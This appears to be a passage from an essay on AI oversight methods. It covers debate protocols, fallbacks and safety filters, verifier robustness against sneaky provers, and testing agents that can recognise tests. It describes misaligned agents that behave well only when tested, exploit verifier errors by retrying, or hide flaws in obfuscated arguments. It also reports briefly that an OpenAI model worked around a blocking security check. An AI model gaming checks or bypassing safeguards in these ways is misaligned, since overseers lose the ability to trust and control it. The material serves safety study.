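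Experiments on debate up to 2024 gave mixed results. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) summarises them. In a 2022 study, debates between people did not make judges with limited time more accurate. In a 2023 study, debate helped human judges more than a single adviser who argued for the right answer half the time. In 2024, debaters trained only to persuade helped both human and model judges. But most of this work used questions about a story that the debaters could read and the judge could not, so it tested whether debate can make up for missing information. The hotel owner's problem is different, because she could read all of her developer's code and still not understand it.

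### Flaws that nobody can find

The halving procedure assumes that the opponent can locate the mistake. Beth Barnes described in 2020 how a dishonest debater can prevent this. Suppose the question is whether a very large number is prime, and the number is the product of two large primes. The dishonest debater says it is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and claims that no range contains one. Both debaters know from a fast test that a factor exists, but finding it is practically impossible. The opponent knows that one of the claims is false but can't say which. Barnes called this an *obfuscated argument*, and such arguments appeared in her experiments without anyone designing them.

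One remedy is to make the debater write out the whole argument in advance. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, the honest side needs little more effort than solving the problem would take, and the judge needs only a fixed number of human judgements, however long the task is. For a legal contract, humans would have to check only a few sentences. But as Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out, a coding system would have to document how and why every piece of its code works, including the pieces that nobody questions.

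In prover-estimator debate, the debaters go into detail only where they disagree. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one to examine further and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this until the remaining claim is small enough for a human to judge. Alice gains in proportion to the errors she correctly identifies, and Bob loses the same amount.

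Bob now estimates how likely each claim is to be true and no longer has to find the flaw. Suppose one of Alice's ten claims is false and neither of them can tell which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever claim Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw among ten more claims at the next level, it is off by about 0.01. Alice therefore gains almost nothing from an argument whose flaw she can't locate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can do this against any strategy Alice uses, with computing effort not too far above hers. However, his effort grows with 2^(3*q), where *q* is the number of claims in each split. This factor is 4,096 for four claims and over a billion for ten, so Alice must split her argument into only a few pieces at a time.

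Honest arguments can lose under these rules. If a true conclusion depends on all ten claims, Bob can again give each a 10% chance of being false, and together these doubts could be enough to reject the conclusion. The protocol can't distinguish this argument from the dishonest one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee a win only for *stable* arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong whenever each claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. An argument that needs all ten claims has ρ = 10. If two-thirds of a large set of studies show that a drug works, the argument that most of them do has ρ = 4, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn its conclusion.

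An honest Alice is guaranteed an expected reward of at least 1/ρ^(*k*+1) after *k* levels of splitting. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1/256 of the largest reward. For the result to be meaningful, Bob's errors must reduce his expected reward by much less than this, and halving the permitted error quadruples the computation he needs. A July 2026 revision corrected the definition of stability because the earlier one had left an error in the main theorem.

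Because the argument must be stable, a developer with a sound website can still lose the debate if his only argument is a long series of steps that all have to hold. He would do better to offer overlapping tests, so that the argument still holds if one of them is in doubt. If no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects correct work, which is safer than accepting bad work but may leave the owner without a website.

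### Keeping a way to stop

The owner could also ask whether she could stop the job tolerably without the developer, rather than whether he will finish it well. A *fallback* is a simple, trusted way to stop the job tolerably from a given state. She accepts a step only if her fallback would still work after it.

Control engineers build this rule into a *predictive safety filter*, which sits between an untrusted controller and the machine. Suppose a learned controller drives a car at 20 metres per second toward an obstacle 60 metres away, and the brakes can slow the car by 8 metres per second every second. The car then needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. The controller proposes to hold its speed for one more second. That would leave 40 metres, which is enough to stop, so the filter allows it. A second later, the controller proposes the same thing again. That would leave only 20 metres, which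 is not enough, so the filter brakes instead, and the car stops 15 metres short of the obstacle.

If the car starts with a stopping plan, a short induction shows that it always has one. If the filter allows the next action, it has already found a plan that works afterwards. If it refuses, the car carries out the first part of its existing plan, and the rest still works. The plan must end in a state that the car can hold indefinitely, such as standing still. The proof holds even if the controller is incompetent or malicious, but it assumes that the filter's model of the brakes is right, with a margin for things like wet roads, and that every command passes through the filter.

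In the database migration, the owner's fallback is to cut off the developer's access and keep the old site running. Of the developer's two possible first steps, only copying the records passes this test, and only if the developer can no longer reach the original.

The fallback also lowers how much she needs to trust him. With the values used earlier, a finished job that began with a copy is worth 90 and the old site is worth 50. If stopping costs nothing, a failed job leaves her with the original 50, so any chance of success justifies letting him try. If a failed job costs her 5 in double entry and wasted fees, the probability that he follows through must be at least (50 − 45)/(90 − 45), or about 11%, compared with 50% for the rewrite in place.

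To do this, she has to give up the quicker method, which was worth 100 with a perfect finisher. She also has to keep the fallback working. Once guests start booking on the new site, the old one gets out of date, and after a busy week, switching back would lose hundreds of reservations. A program she controls could write each new booking to both sites, and she could practise switching back before she needs to. Shutting down the old site removes the fallback, but by then she can run her outcome check on the finished site, so she has to assume little about the remaining steps.

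No fallback can make the developer forget a guest list he has read. For harms like this, she has to limit what he can see or do during the step. He can build the site with invented guests, and a trusted program can load the real records at the end. If he has to test refunds on the live site, a $100 cap limits what he can take before she notices.

The fallback guarantees only that the work can stop in a tolerable state. A developer who copied the records and then did nothing would pass every check, so the owner still needs deadlines and outcome checks to get a website. The developer must also be unable to bypass her control, because the proof offers no protection if an agent can get around the filter. OpenAI's long-running model, for example, worked around a security check that had blocked it.

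### When the agent keeps trying

Debates and fallbacks both leave some judgements to a verifier who can make mistakes, and an agent that retries after each rejection can find those mistakes. If the verifier were perfect, retries would only help. Suppose she accepts every good step and 1% of bad ones, and the agent keeps proposing steps until she accepts one. If nine in ten proposals are good, about one accepted step in 900 is bad. On a harder task where one proposal in a hundred is good, about half of the accepted steps are bad, even though the verifier is just as accurate. This can happen without the agent trying to deceive her.

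Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025) also point out in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that a verifier trained on typical solutions may have a low error rate only on solutions like those. An agent that revises its work after each rejection soon produces solutions unlike any in the training data, and the measured error rate doesn't guarantee how accurately the verifier will judge them.

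The owner can limit the total risk by limiting the number of attempts, if she knows that each attempt has at most a chance η of getting a bad step accepted, whatever the agent tries. With *T* steps and at most *k* attempts at each, the chance of accepting any bad step is at most *kTη*. For 50 steps and η = 0.001, allowing three attempts per step instead of one raises the bound from 5% to 15%.

Balcan and colleagues also define a stricter standard, under which the verifier must accept no faulty solution for most problems, so retrying cannot get one accepted on those problems. A verifier can learn to meet this standard from relatively few example problems if it only has to accept a handful of model solutions. The number of examples it needs then grows with the logarithm of the number of possible checking rules, which is about 14 for a million rules. If it must also accept most other correct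 solutions, the number of examples can grow in proportion to the number of rules. The owner could apply the version that needs fewer examples by accepting only databases on an engineer's approved list. The developer could then never get a bad database accepted by proposing more of them, but the owner would also reject any good database that the engineer had left out.

Kirchner and colleagues tried to make a verifier harder to fool by training it against an agent rewarded for fooling it. They used grade-school mathematics problems and models from the GPT-4 family. A large model, the prover, learned two roles. In the helpful role, it was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced a much smaller verifier, and in the sneaky role, for wrong solutions that convinced it. In each round, they trained a new verifier on solutions that included those from earlier provers.

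They then trained separate attackers against the verifiers. After the initial round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against verifiers with about a hundredth of the prover's training compute. Verifiers with a thousandth of the compute remained vulnerable to two of the three kinds of attack until the fourth round. Verifiers with a ten-thousandth of the compute made the training unstable, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust.

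The training also helped human contractors, who had 45 seconds per solution and judged the helpful prover's work more accurately as the rounds went on. A prover trained only to get the right answer solved more problems, but its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. Kirchner and colleagues call the helpful prover's lower accuracy a legibility tax. Their method needed the correct answers for training, and its success against three kinds of attack doesn't show that it would work against others.

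### Tests that the agent can recognise

The owner might instead test the developer before giving him the real job, by having him convert invented records and checking whether he keeps the guest list. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) analyses when such tests are informative. The agent in the paper is either aligned, meaning it wants to do what the owner wants, or misaligned. If a misaligned agent can tell tests from real work, it behaves well in every test and badly afterwards. Both kinds of agent then pass, so the tests can't distinguish them.

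Suppose instead that the tests look exactly like the real job and the agent forgets each one. This is possible with software, because the owner can restart the same copy each time. The agent then has to behave well with the same probability *p* every time. If she gives it the real job only after good behaviour in all *N* tests, its chance of getting the job and then misbehaving is

*p*^*N* × (1 − *p*).

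An agent that always behaves well gains nothing by its own standards, and one that always misbehaves never gets the job. Chen and colleagues assume that a misaligned agent gains *R* by misbehaving on the real job and loses 1 by behaving well. Its best choice is then

*p* = *N*/(*N* + 1) × *R*/(*R* + 1).

An aligned agent always passes, but an agent with *R* = 9 passes one test 45% of the time, ten tests 13% of the time, and 100 tests about once in 100,000 times.

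If the agent remembers its tests, the owner can still keep it uncertain by choosing the number of tests at random. But she has to commit to the number she draws, even if that number is zero and she must hand over the job without testing. If she can't commit, random testing fails by backward induction. At the last point where she might give the agent the real job, it knows that no more tests are coming, so a misaligned agent misbehaves. It behaves well until then, so its good behaviour gives her no reason to trust it more than she did at the start. Chen and colleagues prove that she can then do no better than decide based on her initial opinion of the agent.

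Enough tests will expose a misaligned agent even if it gets clues about whether a job is real, provided that every clue also appears in tests with at least some fixed probability. A clue that appears only in real work defeats the method, because the agent can wait for it before misbehaving. For example, the invented guests on the hotel's test site never write back to ask why their booking has disappeared, so an agent that waits for such a message before misusing the guest list would pass any number of tests.
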